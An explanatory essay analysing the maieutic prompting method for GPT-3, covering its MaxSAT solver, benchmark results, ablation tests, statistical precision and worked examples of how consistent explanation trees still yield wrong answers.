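
| Relation between leaf E and claim Q | GPT-3 accepts E | GPT-3 rejects E |
|---|---|---|
| E entails Q | supports True | no effect |
| E contradicts Q | supports False | no effect |
| Q entails E | no effect | supports False |
| Neutral | no effect | no effect |

A rejected leaf can count against the claim but never for it. For it to support True, the solver would need a clause of the form ¬E → Q ("if this explanation is false, the claim is true"), and none of the verifier's labels produces one. Rejecting an objection to the claim can at most remove that objection, so support for True has to come from statements that GPT-3 accepts.

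### Joint choice and majority voting

Maieutic prompting has GPT-3 write equally many explanations for True and for False, so a majority vote like the one in self-consistency would be useless on a maieutic tree. Pruning can make the numbers unequal, but in the full war tree, two explanations for True and two for False survived directly below the claim.

The solver can break such a tie because it considers the support for each explanation. If the verifier labelled the relations as one would expect, the two explanations against the claim, about undeclared victors and the Korean War, each counted with full belief weight. Of the two for the claim, only "the other side must lose" did. The victor-and-loser statement had no belief weight of its own and no accepted statement to support it, so the balance was roughly two to one against the claim.

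When every leaf is linked only to the claim, weighted MaxSAT is in fact no more than a weighted vote. For each leaf on the losing side, the solver gives up the belief, since that is cheaper than the relation. The margin for False is therefore

(sum of weights of leaves that support False) − (sum of weights of leaves that support True)

with the support for each side read from the table above.

These sums are not probabilities, so a margin of 0.92 does not mean the answer is 92% likely to be right. Weighted MaxSAT can find the most probable assignment if the weights are logarithms of odds. The belief weight cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes strong evidence from very strong evidence. A leaf that GPT-3 rates at 99% against 1% has a weight of 0.98, and two leaves at 90% against 10% have weights of 0.80 each. The solver chooses the pair, by 1.60 to 0.98. If the probabilities were accurate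 and the leaves independent, the pair would give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, lower than the single leaf's 99 to 1.

The solver differs from a weighted vote when explanations on the same side contradict each other. Suppose the claim is that butterflies fly with 3 wings, and GPT-3 writes two reasons against it: butterflies have 4 wings, with weight 0.9, and butterflies have only 2 wings, with weight 0.7. A weighted vote would count 1.6 against the claim. But the two reasons can't both be true, so even if the solver labels the claim false, it has to reject one of them, losing at least 0.7. If it labels the claim true, it has to reject both, losing 1.6. The pair adds only the difference, 0.9, to the case for False, the same as the stronger reason would add alone. Two paraphrases of one reason don't conflict, so the solver counts both in full.

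## How large were the gains, and what produced them?

In 2022, Jung and colleagues tested maieutic prompting on text-davinci-001, the version of GPT-3 that made the errors about smoke, numbers and butterflies. They compared it with four other ways of prompting the same model and with smaller, fine-tuned models. Maieutic prompting beat the best of the other prompting methods by 9 to 11 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They tested the effect of removing parts of the method on only one benchmark, where well over half of the lead depended on the verifier.

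### The three benchmarks

All three benchmarks consist of short English statements to judge true or false. About half are true, so guessing scores about 50%.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2021) built *COM2SENSE* from pairs of statements, one true and one false. They paid workers to write a statement and then change a few words to reverse the answer. In one pair, the true statement is that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up dropped milk, and the false one replaces the milk with cereal. Workers earned a bonus when a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model misjudged a statement, and Singh and colleagues threw out pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. People judged 96.5% of a sample correctly.

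The 100 questions that Jung and colleagues inspected by hand came from CommonsenseQA 2.0 (CSQA 2.0), a dataset built through a game. Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) gave players points for writing questions that another RoBERTa-large model got wrong, and extra points for using certain phrases. One player, given the phrases "playing card" and "is capable of", wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". The team retrained the model five times during the game so that tricks that had fooled it would soon stop working. They kept 14,343 of 144,682 questions. Human accuracy was 94.1%, but some of the official answers are probably wrong. A program set them from players' votes, and in a hand-labelled sample it was right on 92% of the questions it accepted, before some further filtering.

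*CREAK* is a set of claims about particular people, things and ideas. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked workers to choose a Wikipedia topic and make up a claim about it, such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick". Recognizing that this is true requires a fact (he is good at flying) and some common sense (people can teach what they are good at). Of 100 claims the researchers examined, 54 needed both, 28 needed mainly common sense and 18 needed only a fact. The researchers collected the claims without using a model. They removed about 18% of the evaluation claims as subjective, ambiguous or not factual, and the majority vote of human judges was right on 99% of the rest.

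### The scores

The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means *Maieutic Prompting* gives no figure. "Pairs" is pairwise accuracy on the Com2Sense test set, and "contrast" is accuracy on a CREAK set of closely matched true and false claims.

| Method | Com2Sense dev | Com2Sense test | Com2Sense pairs | CREAK dev | CREAK test | CREAK contrast | CSQA 2.0 dev | CSQA 2.0 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
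| *Fine-tuned models* | | | | | | | | |
| RoBERTa-large | 62.8 | 59.4 | 33.3 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 61.5 | – | – |
| T5-large | 62.8 | 60.6 | 41.8 | – | – | – | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| T5-3B | 73.2 | – | – | 85.6 | 85.1 | 70.0 | – | 60.2 |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 75.1 | 71.3 | 51.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | – | – | 89.5 | – | 75.2 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Unicorn-11B | – | – | – | – | – | – | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| *Prompting GPT-3* | | | | | | | | |
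| Standard few-shot | 58.1 | – | – | 60.3 | – | 55.2 | 54.1 | – |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | – | – | 64.8 | – | 59.4 | 59.6 | – |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | – | – | 70.5 | – | 64.8 | 60.8 | – |
| Generated knowledge | 61.8 | – | – | 75.4 | – | 68.2 | 59.7 | – |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 69.5 | 68.3 |

The abstract of *Maieutic Prompting* advertises up to 20% better accuracy than "state-of-the-art prompting methods". This almost certainly refers to the CREAK development set, where maieutic prompting scored 85.2% and chain of thought 64.8%, a difference of 20.4 points. But chain of thought was not the strongest competitor there. Generated knowledge prompting reached 75.4%, which cuts the lead to 9.8 points. The leads over the best alternative on each development set are much more alike:

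| Benchmark | Best other prompting method | Lead (points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | Generated knowledge, 61.8 | 10.7 | 28% |
| CSQA 2.0 | Self-consistency, 60.8 | 8.7 | 22% |
| CREAK | Generated knowledge, 75.4 | 9.8 | 40% |

These are large gains for a method that leaves GPT-3 unchanged. On Com2Sense, voting over many chains of thought scored 61.4%, no better than the 61.6% from a single chain, as one might expect if GPT-3's chains tend to reach the same wrong answer when it misjudges a statement.

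The baselines do not seem to have been unusually weak. Talmor and colleagues had already tried few-shot GPT-3 on CSQA 2.0 and got 52.9% after a lot of work on the prompt, close to the 54.1% in the table. Jung and colleagues gave self-consistency and generated knowledge prompting 20 explanations per question, two more than the largest maieutic tree can hold. They took maieutic prompting's lead as confirmation that going deeper uses samples more efficiently than going wider, but this comparison alone does not show that, because only maieutic prompting had a solver, extra verdicts from GPT-3 and a second trained model.

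Jung and colleagues chose the settings for every method by its accuracy on the development set, which could have inflated the development scores. Maieutic prompting's test scores were 2.5 points higher than its development scores on Com2Sense, 0.1 higher on CREAK and 1.2 lower on CSQA 2.0, so tuning probably did little to inflate its results. The other prompting methods have no test scores, so maieutic prompting's leads over them were measured only on development data.

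### Pairs of opposite statements

A model can score well on single statements even if it can't tell a statement from its opposite. If it calls both the milk statement and the cereal statement true, it gets one of the two right. To score on pairwise accuracy, a model must judge both statements correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

Maieutic prompting judged 75.0% of Com2Sense statements correctly, and it judged both statements correctly in 68.7% of pairs. If its two verdicts in a pair were independent, it would have got both right in only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of pairs. Its errors also tended to fall together on the same pairs. UnifiedQA-3B, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, was right on 71.3% of statements and on both statements in 51.3% of pairs, close to the 51% expected if its verdicts were independent.

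It did this while judging each statement without seeing its partner. Singh and colleagues found that seeing both makes the task easier. DeBERTa-large, another fine-tuned model, scored 63.5% on separate statements and 70.6% when it had to pick the true statement in each pair.

Jung and colleagues wrote that the gap between maieutic prompting and the baselines "widens substantially" on such matched statements. It did widen for the fine-tuned models. UnifiedQA-3B trailed by 3.7 points on single Com2Sense test statements and by 17.4 on pairs, and T5-11B went from 4.3 points ahead on the CREAK development set to 2.2 behind on the contrast set. But the gap narrowed for the other prompting methods on CREAK, where maieutic prompting's lead over generated knowledge prompting shrank from 9.8 points to 9.2, and its lead over chain of thought from 20.4 to 18.0. The claim can't be checked for these methods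 on Com2Sense because they have no pairwise scores.

The scores on the contrast set also appear to come from two versions of it. Onoe and colleagues described the set in 2021 as 200 claims, which they made by rewriting 100 existing ones into a true and a false version each. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025), which uses CREAK, lists 500. Maieutic prompting's 77.4% is 387 correct answers out of 500, but it is impossible on 200 claims, where every score is a multiple of 0.5%. The other prompting scores also fit 500. RoBERTa-large's 61.5% fits 200 claims but not 500, so it apparently comes from the older, smaller set. If so, its 15.9-point gap from maieutic prompting compares results on different questions. T5-11B's 75.2% fits 500, but with that many claims its 2.2-point gap from maieutic prompting is too small to show which is more accurate.

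### Is the method "fully unsupervised"?

The abstract also calls maieutic prompting a "fully unsupervised approach" that performs competitively with supervised models. Supervised models learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answers, and an unsupervised method should need no such labels.

By that standard, the description is too strong. The prompt contains six solved examples, each with its correct verdict and an explanation. Jung and colleagues used the labelled answers in the development sets to choose the tree's size and the method of generating text. The verifier was trained on MNLI, a dataset labelled by people.

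Jung and colleagues call the method "unsupervised" because nobody trained GPT-3 or the verifier on answers from the benchmarks. The fine-tuned competitors did learn from such answers, with CREAK supplying 10,176 labelled claims for training and Com2Sense 804 pairs, or 1,608 statements. This difference matters to someone who has a new kind of claim to check and no labelled data. "Few-shot", which Jung and colleagues also call the method, and "no task-specific training" both describe it accurately.

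Jung and colleagues gave the other prompting methods the same six examples and tuned them too, so neither the examples nor the tuning affects the comparison with maieutic prompting. But only maieutic prompting had a verifier, which does affect the comparison.

The evidence that maieutic prompting is competitive with supervised models is good but uneven. On the CSQA 2.0 test set, it scored between T5-11B and Unicorn-11B, two fine-tuned models of 11 billion parameters. On the CREAK development set, it was within half a point of T5-3B and 4.3 points behind T5-11B. On Com2Sense, it had the best test score in the table, but the table has no test score for T5-11B, which was 4.7 points ahead on the development set. GPT-3, the model being prompted, is about 16 times the size of the largest of these supervised models. The comparison therefore shows that a very large general model, with the right procedure,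 could roughly match much smaller specialized ones.

Jung and colleagues noted that maieutic prompting was the only prompting method to beat even RoBERTa-large, their smallest supervised model, on Com2Sense and CREAK. Beating it is less impressive on Com2Sense, because Singh and colleagues had kept only pairs in which at least one statement fooled a version of RoBERTa-large. CREAK was not filtered this way, and maieutic prompting led by 4.6 points on its development set.

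### Removing one part at a time

To find out where the gains came from, Jung and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time and measuring accuracy on the Com2Sense development set.

| Version | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: two levels, three explanations per verdict | 72.5 | – |
| GPT-3 explains without a supplied verdict | 68.4 | 4.1 |
| Most probable text at both levels (greedy) | 67.2 | 5.3 |
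| Random sampling at both levels (nucleus) | 72.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3's likelihoods in place of the verifier | 65.6 | 6.9 |
| One level only | 61.3 | 11.2 |
| One explanation per verdict at the first level | 62.4 | 10.1 |

Replacing the verifier cuts the method's lead over generated knowledge prompting from 10.7 points to 3.8, so 6.9 points of the lead depend on the only component that brings in outside training. As Jung and colleagues emphasized, the method still beat the baselines without the verifier.

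The result is hard to interpret because the replacement removes both the ability to catch explanations that contradict their supplied verdict and the ability to link statements on different branches. No published test restores only one of them. Jung and colleagues also did not give the verifier to a competing method. They could have had it judge whether each of the 20 statements from generated knowledge prompting supports or opposes the claim, then added up the results. This might have closed much of the gap, since GPT-3's most common error was to write a sound explanation and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The comparison therefore cannot separate the value of the tree from the value of a second model that is better at inference.

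The test with one level is evidence that the tree helps. With only first-level explanations, maieutic prompting scored 61.3%, slightly below chain of thought and generated knowledge prompting, even though it still had the supplied verdicts, the verifier and the solver. Adding a second level raised the score by 11.2 points, and adding a third brought no further gain (72.4%).

It is less clear why the second level helped so much. Jung and colleagues intended it to make GPT-3 check its own explanations, but it also has two other effects. It saves some unstable first-level explanations from pruning, and it gives the solver new statements that the verifier can link directly to the claim as evidence. In the war example, the refutation of "there is always a victor and a loser" did not change the margin unless the verifier added a further relation, so checking alone may not account for a gain of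 this size. A fair test would compare the full tree with a single level of nine explanations per verdict, which has the same maximum of 18 explanations, but Jung and colleagues varied the number of first-level explanations only in trees with two levels.

In those trees, accuracy rose from 62.4% with one explanation per verdict to 66.5% with two and 72.5% with three, then levelled off, with 71.5% for five and 72.1% for ten. Jung and colleagues attributed the levelling off to GPT-3 starting to repeat itself when it writes more reasons for the same verdict.

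With greedy decoding, three requests return the same text, so the tree should in effect have only one explanation per verdict. Yet greedy decoding scored 67.2%, almost five points more than the tree limited to one explanation per verdict. If that smaller tree used random sampling at the first level, as the full method does, the likely reason is that greedy decoding produces better explanations. GPT-3's most probable explanation would then help about as much as two random ones. This would also fit the slightly lower score from sampling at every level, which Jung and colleagues attribute to slightly more errors in the explanations.

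Supplying the verdict before the explanation added 4.1 points. This is some support for having GPT-3 generate explanations both for and against a claim, although the test doesn't distinguish between the two proposed benefits, more varied explanations and more specific ones.

These losses overlap, so they can't be added up as shares of the gain. They total 38.1 points, while the full method is only 14.4 points better than standard few-shot prompting on the same questions. Each test removes one part and keeps all the others, so a gain that depends on two parts together is counted twice. If two parts raise accuracy by 10 points together and by nothing separately, removing either one lowers accuracy by 10 points, and the two losses add up to 20. Something like this probably happens with the verifier and the second level, since the verifier has more to compare in a larger tree and the extra statements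 are of little use if nothing relates them correctly. Greedy decoding and the one-explanation tree overlap in another way, because both remove variety at the first level.

### How precise are the ablation figures?

The precision of these figures depends on the size of the Com2Sense development set, which contains 804 statements. Singh and colleagues list its size as 402 because their table counts complementary pairs. The three parts of the dataset total 3,985 pairs, which matches the roughly 4,000 they report collecting.

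The accuracy figures point the same way. The trees with two and three levels scored 72.5% and 72.4%. With 402 statements, one more correct answer would raise the score by 0.25 points, so two different scores could not be that close. With 804 statements each answer is worth 0.12 points, and the two scores are 583 and 582 correct answers. (The 65.6% for the version without the verifier doesn't quite fit, as the nearest possible scores round to 65.5% and 65.7%. It may be a rounding slip.)

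If the 804 statements were independent, a score of 72.5% would have a margin of sampling error of about 3 points either way. The true margin is somewhat wider, because the statements come in pairs and maieutic prompting often gets both right or both wrong. If that happens as often as it did on the test set, the margin is about 4 points.

These margins apply to single scores. Two methods that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, depending on how often their verdicts differ. The full lead of 10.7 points is 86 statements, too many to be luck on any reasonable assumption. Without the verifier, the lead is about 31 statements. By the usual 5% standard, that would be distinguishable from chance only if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 240 of the 804 statements. Jung and colleagues did not publish the individual answers, so the number of disagreements can't be checked.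 Maieutic prompting without its verifier may therefore have been no better than generated knowledge prompting on this benchmark.

The loss of 4.1 points from omitting the verdict is similar in size and similarly uncertain. The losses of more than 10 points, from removing a level or leaving one explanation per verdict, are large enough to trust. The 0.5-point difference between sampling everywhere and using the chosen mixture amounts to four statements, which is too few to favor either. All of these figures come from a single benchmark, and each part's importance could differ considerably on CREAK, which depends more on factual knowledge.

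### Other prompts

Results from few-shot prompting can depend on which examples a user picks and on their order. Jung and colleagues reran the methods on Com2Sense with three sets of examples, and with five orderings of one set. Self-consistency and maieutic prompting both combine many explanations, so a single odd one has less influence. Their results varied much less than those of the other two methods.

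They also reported slightly less variation for maieutic prompting than for self-consistency, but three or five runs are too few to establish such a small difference. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.5 and 6 times the measured one.

### StrategyQA and a second implementation

Jung and colleagues added a fourth benchmark, StrategyQA, in an appendix. Its yes-or-no questions, such as whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, take several unstated steps to answer. Standard prompting scored 56.3%, chain of thought 58.2% and maieutic prompting 60.7%. A version that also broke the question into simpler ones (decomposition) reached 61.4%.

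The 2.5-point lead over chain of thought is far smaller than the leads of 9.9 to 20.4 points on the main benchmarks, possibly because a question with several steps needs facts that work only in combination. For example, the fact that penguins live in cold places is relevant to a question about penguins in Miami only when combined with the fact that Miami is warm. The verifier compares statements two at a time, so it may label each fact neutral towards the answer, which leaves the solver with nothing linking the facts to the answer. Decomposition added only 0.7 points, although it should help with this problem.

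Independent tests of the method are scarce. *Recursive Reasoning*, by Sandipan Majhi, rebuilt it around Flan-T5, a Google model much smaller than GPT-3 and already fine-tuned on many labelled tasks. Majhi tried two variants, two random seeds, and either RoBERTa or Flan-T5 itself as the verifier. With Flan-T5 as the verifier too, the second variant scored 83.4% and 84.0% on what must be CREAK, judging by the 85.2% that Majhi quotes for the original. The first variant scored only 70.5% with one of the same seeds, so implementation details changed the score by more than 13 points.

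Majhi's high scores on CREAK show that others can get the procedure to work with a smaller model, Flan-T5. The scores are weak evidence that the procedure produced them, because Flan-T5 might have done about as well if asked directly for a verdict.

On StrategyQA, all eight of Majhi's scores lie between 48.0% and 52.0%. Majhi reports them as maximum accuracy ("Max Acc"). If that means the best of several runs, the scores overstate the method's accuracy. Even so, they are no better than chance, since the best of five runs of random guessing on this set's 229 questions would average about 54%. Flan-T5's explanations may be part of the problem. Wei and colleagues had found that smaller models write fluent reasoning that makes no sense, and a solver can only choose among such statements, not repair them.

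Later researchers have used the Socratic idea, though not always with the tree. *SocREval* (2023) applies maieutics to grading by having a language model write a qualitative analysis of another model's answer before scoring the answer from 1 to 5. The paper cites Jung and colleagues for comparison, but its procedure has no recursive explanations, so its results are not evidence for or against the 2022 scores.

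## How can a consistent tree support a false answer?

The solver chooses the truth values that best fit GPT-3's beliefs and the verifier's relations. Either can be wrong, so statements can fit together well and still support the wrong verdict. A small change to the war tree can produce such a case.

### One false belief in the war tree

In the short war tree, the solver labelled "War cannot have a tie" (Q) false by a margin of 0.92. The tree included E_TF, which refuted the statement that there is always a victor and a loser (E_T). Suppose that GPT-3 had instead defended E_T with the sentence "In any conflict there is a winner and a loser" (E_TT), that it had accepted E_TT with the same weight of 0.98, and that the verifier had labelled E_TT as entailing E_T. The example is hypothetical because GPT-3 consistently rejected this sentence when it wrote it in the full war tree.

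The clauses again have a total weight of 4.90, but this time no assignment satisfies them all. The best five assignments each break one clause:

| E_TT | E_T | E_F | Q | Clause broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | belief in E_F | 3.98 |
| False | False | True | False | belief in E_TT | 3.92 |
| True | True | True | True | E_F → ¬Q | 3.90 |
| True | True | True | False | E_T → Q | 3.90 |
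| True | False | True | False | E_TT → E_T | 3.90 |

The second row matches the facts, but the first row scores 0.06 higher, so the solver would answer that war cannot have a tie. Every relation clause holds in the first row, and the accepted statements form a coherent argument: any conflict has a winner and a loser, so any war does, so no war can end in a tie. The only sign of the error is that the solver has rejected E_F, the true statement that many wars ended without a declared victor.

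Adding more relations would not help. Even if the verifier found that E_F contradicts both E_T and E_TT, the margin would stay at 0.06, because the top two rows already satisfy those clauses. The integrity test doesn't help either, since a false statement passes it if the model consistently labels that statement true.

The verdict depends on which of two statements GPT-3 gives more weight, a falsehood at 0.98 or a fact at 0.92. Another accepted reason against the claim would reverse the verdict if its weight were above 0.06. GPT-3 generated such a reason, about the Korean War, in the full tree.

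### True reasons and a wrong answer

The solver can return a wrong answer even when the explanations it accepts are all more or less true. *Maieutic Prompting* includes one such failure, on the claim "In football, the top division almost always contains the same clubs". The official answer is True, but the solver returned False.

| Explanation | GPT-3's verdict | Solver's label |
|---|---|---|
| The league has a system of promotion and relegation | integral/True | True |
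| Clubs seldom move between the top two divisions | not integral | False |
| Clubs in the top two divisions are at a similar level | integral/False | False |
| Many teams change division from one year to the next | not integral | True |
| Many teams get relegated | integral/True | True |

Many teams do get relegated, but the Premier League, the top English division, relegates only three of its 20 clubs each season. Relegation is a reason to doubt the claim, but a much weaker one once we know how few clubs go down. Logicians call this kind of inference defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable until further information undermines it.

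The solver cannot represent a reason that other information can override. If the verifier labels the relegation statement E as contradicting the claim Q, the solver receives E → ¬Q, which rules out every case where both are true. No other statement in the tree can withdraw that clause. The facts require accepting both E and Q, but that would add a penalty of 1. Rejecting E would add only its belief weight, and rejecting Q would add no penalty.

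Suppose that GPT-3 had also written that 17 of the 20 clubs stay up each year, and had assigned this more confidence than the relegation statement. The solver would then have correctly answered True, but the strict link between the claim and "many teams get relegated" would have forced it to label that statement false, even though it is true.

In the actual tree, the claim had no support. The best argument for it was that clubs seldom move between divisions, but GPT-3 gave inconsistent answers about this, so the statement had no belief clause. The only surviving explanation below it was that clubs are at a similar level. GPT-3 rejected this explanation, which would be a poor reason anyway, since evenly matched clubs should change places more often. GPT-3 generated the explanation about promotion and relegation to support the claim, but if anything that explanation counts against the claim.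 The verifier almost certainly didn't label it as entailing the claim, because the solver would then have rejected it along with the claim.

The two explanations about teams changing division and getting relegated make nearly the same point. Whether the solver counted both depends on the shape of the tree, which the published diagram shows inconsistently. The drawing puts the relegation statement below the one about changing division, but the list beside it numbers both as direct reasons against the claim. The diagram marks only three statements as integral, which fits the drawing. If the drawing is right, only the relegation statement had a belief weight, so the solver counted the point once. That was enough to produce the false answer because there was nothing on the other side.

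Claims like this one are common in CSQA 2.0, where players earned extra points for using certain phrases. Talmor and colleagues report that 10.1% of the questions use "always", "almost always", "sometimes", "almost never" or "never", and another 10.7% use phrases such as "all", "most", "few" or "at least one". Strict implication suits claims about "all" or "never", because one exception refutes them. But an exception only makes a claim about "most" or "almost always" less likely, and the verifier has no label for that.

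### Accepting the reasons on both sides

In the football tree, the solver at least rejected the explanations that conflicted with its answer. In another failure from *Maieutic Prompting*, it accepted every explanation on both sides. The claim was "Everyone is capable of moving lower in the food chain", with the official answer False. Four explanations survived pruning:

- Every living being can get energy from lower in the food chain (a reason for True).
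- Humans are omnivores and can eat both plants and animals (a reason for True).
- Some people can't digest complex proteins, so they need to eat lower in the food chain (a reason for False).
- Some people can't digest complex carbohydrates and proteins, so they must eat from the higher end (a reason for False).

GPT-3 accepted all four, and the solver labelled them and the claim true. Yet the explanation about eating from the higher end is a direct objection, since people who must eat there can't move lower. If the verifier had labelled it as contradicting the claim, the solver could not have satisfied every constraint, and overriding one of GPT-3's beliefs would have carried the smallest penalty. The solver overrode none, so the verifier almost certainly labelled the objection neutral.

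By the solver's standard, this tree is about as consistent as possible, since the assignment satisfies every belief clause and, as far as the published labels show, every relation clause. The answer is still wrong because the one relation that mattered was missing and the statement about every living being is false.

GPT-3 wrote the explanation about people who need to eat lower in the food chain as a reason against the claim, but people who need to do so presumably can.

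The opposite error occurred with the claim "A city will always have transient traffic", which is labeled true. When asked why the claim was false, GPT-3 wrote "A city will have both transient and non-transient traffic" and "A city will have a mix of both transient and local traffic". Both statements imply that the claim is true. GPT-3 seems to have argued against a different claim, that *all* of a city's traffic is transient. The solver accepted both statements, along with "People in a city are always coming and going", a reason for True, but still answered False.

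Jung and colleagues published the truth values for this tree but not the verifier's labels, so we can only infer the cause. The verifier may have mistakenly labelled "both transient and non-transient" as contradicting the claim. It could easily have made the same mistake on the near-identical statement about a mix.

Another possibility involves the only explanation that the solver rejected, "People passing through a city will always be there". This nearly paraphrases the claim, so the verifier may have labelled the claim as entailing it. GPT-3 rejected it, perhaps because it can also mean that the same people never leave. A rejected statement counts against any claim that entails it, so the awkward wording could have made an explanation that supports the claim count as evidence against it. Alternatively, the solver may have had no relevant relations and broken a tie.

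### Ratings of the accepted explanations

Jung and colleagues assessed the accepted explanations more generally using 100 questions from the CSQA 2.0 development set, of which maieutic prompting had answered 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. Six experts in language processing rated the explanations that the solver had labelled true, judging whether all, some or none of those for each question were grammatical, relevant, factual and helpful. Their agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

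Almost all the explanations were grammatical. The share of questions on which every explanation was relevant was the same for right and wrong answers, 76.67%. The two groups differed on the other criteria:

| Criterion | Answer | All | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Right | 64.67% | 28.67% | 6.67% |
| Factual | Wrong | 42.67% | 42.67% | 14.67% |
| Helpful | Right | 64.67% | 22.00% | 13.34% |
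| Helpful | Wrong | 23.33% | 42.67% | 34.00% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/150, to within rounding, so each of the 50 questions in a group apparently received three ratings. If only the questions count as independent, the 22-point gap in factuality is a little over twice its standard error, and the 41-point gap in helpfulness is more than four times its own. Both gaps are probably real, but the size of the factuality gap is uncertain.

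The May 2022 version of *Maieutic Prompting* counted an explanation as "helpful" if it explicitly led to either of the two answers. The October version requires it to lead to the correct answer. Under that definition, a low score for wrong answers is to be expected, because explanations that lead to the correct answer should usually have produced it. The 23.33% is surprising because, in those cases, every accepted explanation pointed to the correct answer and the solver still returned the other one. The city tree looks like an example of this.

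The factuality ratings also show how much a user would gain by checking the explanations. Maieutic prompting answered 69.5% of the development questions correctly. If the 100 rated questions were typical, about 45% of all questions had a right answer with wholly factual explanations (0.695 × 0.6467), and about 13% had a wrong answer with wholly factual explanations (0.305 × 0.4267). So if a user checked every accepted explanation and found them all true, the answer would still be wrong about 22% of the time (13 out of 58), which is not much better than the 30.5% error rate without checking.

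If the user found at least one false explanation, the answer would still be right about 58% of the time. The solver may have accepted a false statement irrelevant to the claim, or a bad argument for a true conclusion.

### Were the questions unclear?

Jung and colleagues were surprised that GPT-3 so often gave factual and helpful explanations along with an answer marked wrong. They said that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer and that the explanations made a good case for the alternative, and they gave the football claim as an example. It is debatable whether 17 of 20 clubs counts as "almost always the same clubs", and the claim about moving lower in the food chain is hard to interpret.

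Human performance on CSQA 2.0 puts a rough limit on how much of the error this reply can explain. Talmor and colleagues found that individual people agreed with the official answer on 90.3% of questions, and majority votes on 94.1%. Even if every disagreement came from an unclear or mislabelled question, and maieutic prompting got all of those questions wrong, they would account for at most 9.7 of its 30.5 points of error, or about a third. The majority-vote figure lowers this to 5.9 points, or about a fifth. The true share should be lower, because a method that guessed on unclear questions would match the official answer about half the time.

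The reply is more plausible for the narrower group it was about, wrong answers with wholly helpful explanations. These make up about 7% of all questions (0.305 × 0.2333), which is about the same as the share on which people disagree with the official answer. Unclear questions could therefore account for many answers in this group, but only if a large part of the unclear questions fell into it. They can't account for most wrong answers overall.

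Com2Sense probably has even fewer doubtful questions. Singh and colleagues had three people check each sample, partly to catch ambiguity, and the checkers agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.989 (where 1 is perfect). When other people judged the statements, their majority vote was right on 96.5% of them. Maieutic prompting got 25% of the test statements wrong, so unclear statements could explain at most about 3.5 of those 25 points.

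### Getting both statements of a pair wrong

The statements in Com2Sense come in pairs, so the published scores can also be used to work out how often a method got both statements in a pair wrong.

Let a be the accuracy on single statements and p the pairwise accuracy. Let m be the share with exactly one right, and b the share with both wrong. Every pair falls into one of these groups, so p + m + b = 1. A pair with one right answer contributes half its statements to the accuracy, so a = p + m/2. Solving for b gives

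b = 1 − 2a + p

For example, Singh and colleagues illustrate their metric with three pairs of statements. The model judges half of the statements correctly, but it gets both statements right in only one pair. The formula gives b = 1 − 1 + 1/3 = 1/3, so the model gets both statements wrong in one of the three pairs.

The formula assumes that every statement in the test set has its partner there too, and that both scores cover the same statements. Singh and colleagues kept partners together when they split the dataset, and they describe the test set as 2,779 pairs, so the assumption looks safe. The figures below are calculated from the published scores. Nobody has published a direct count for maieutic prompting.

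| Method | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Wrong statements whose partner is also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maieutic prompting | 68.7% | 12.6% | 18.7% | 75% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 51.3% | 40.1% | 8.6% | 30% |
| RoBERTa-large | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% | 36% |
| T5-large | 41.8% | 37.4% | 20.7% | 53% |

Maieutic prompting got both statements wrong in about 520 pairs, compared with about 240 for UnifiedQA-3B, although maieutic prompting was more accurate on single statements.

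A method that calls the true statement false and the false one true gives opposite verdicts, as a consistent method should, but both are wrong. For instance, a model that wrongly ranks brooms above mops for spilled liquid could reject the true statement about milk and accept the false one about cereal, with explanations that fit each verdict.

Maieutic prompting gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its partner in 87.4% of pairs (68.7 + 18.7), compared with 59.9% for UnifiedQA-3B. This greater consistency accounts for its large lead in pairwise accuracy. But when maieutic prompting gave opposite verdicts, both were correct 79% of the time, compared with 86% for UnifiedQA-3B.

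A model can have a low "both wrong" figure without being accurate. If it answered True to everything, it would get exactly one statement in each pair right, so it would never get both wrong. UnifiedQA-3B's typical error was to give both statements the same verdict, which anyone can see by comparing its two answers. If a model instead inverts the pair, calling the true statement false and the false one true, comparing the answers doesn't reveal the error.

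### Five causes of error

An error that recurs across GPT-3's answers is the hardest cause to detect because it affects both the explanations and the verdicts on them, so asking again doesn't expose it. Such errors would produce the inverted pairs, although a mistake by the verifier could also produce them.

More recent models have the same problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions, took each model's most probable answer, and then drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

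Tan and colleagues also tried to detect both kinds of error automatically, on four models. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. One detector measured how much the sampled answers varied in meaning. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, no better than chance. Another asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True", much as maieutic prompting does for its belief weights, but without checking the negation. It did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75, though still worse than the 0.67 to 0.85 it scored on inconsistent errors. The models were answering open questions, not judging claims true or false, so the figures don't carry over directly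 to maieutic trees.

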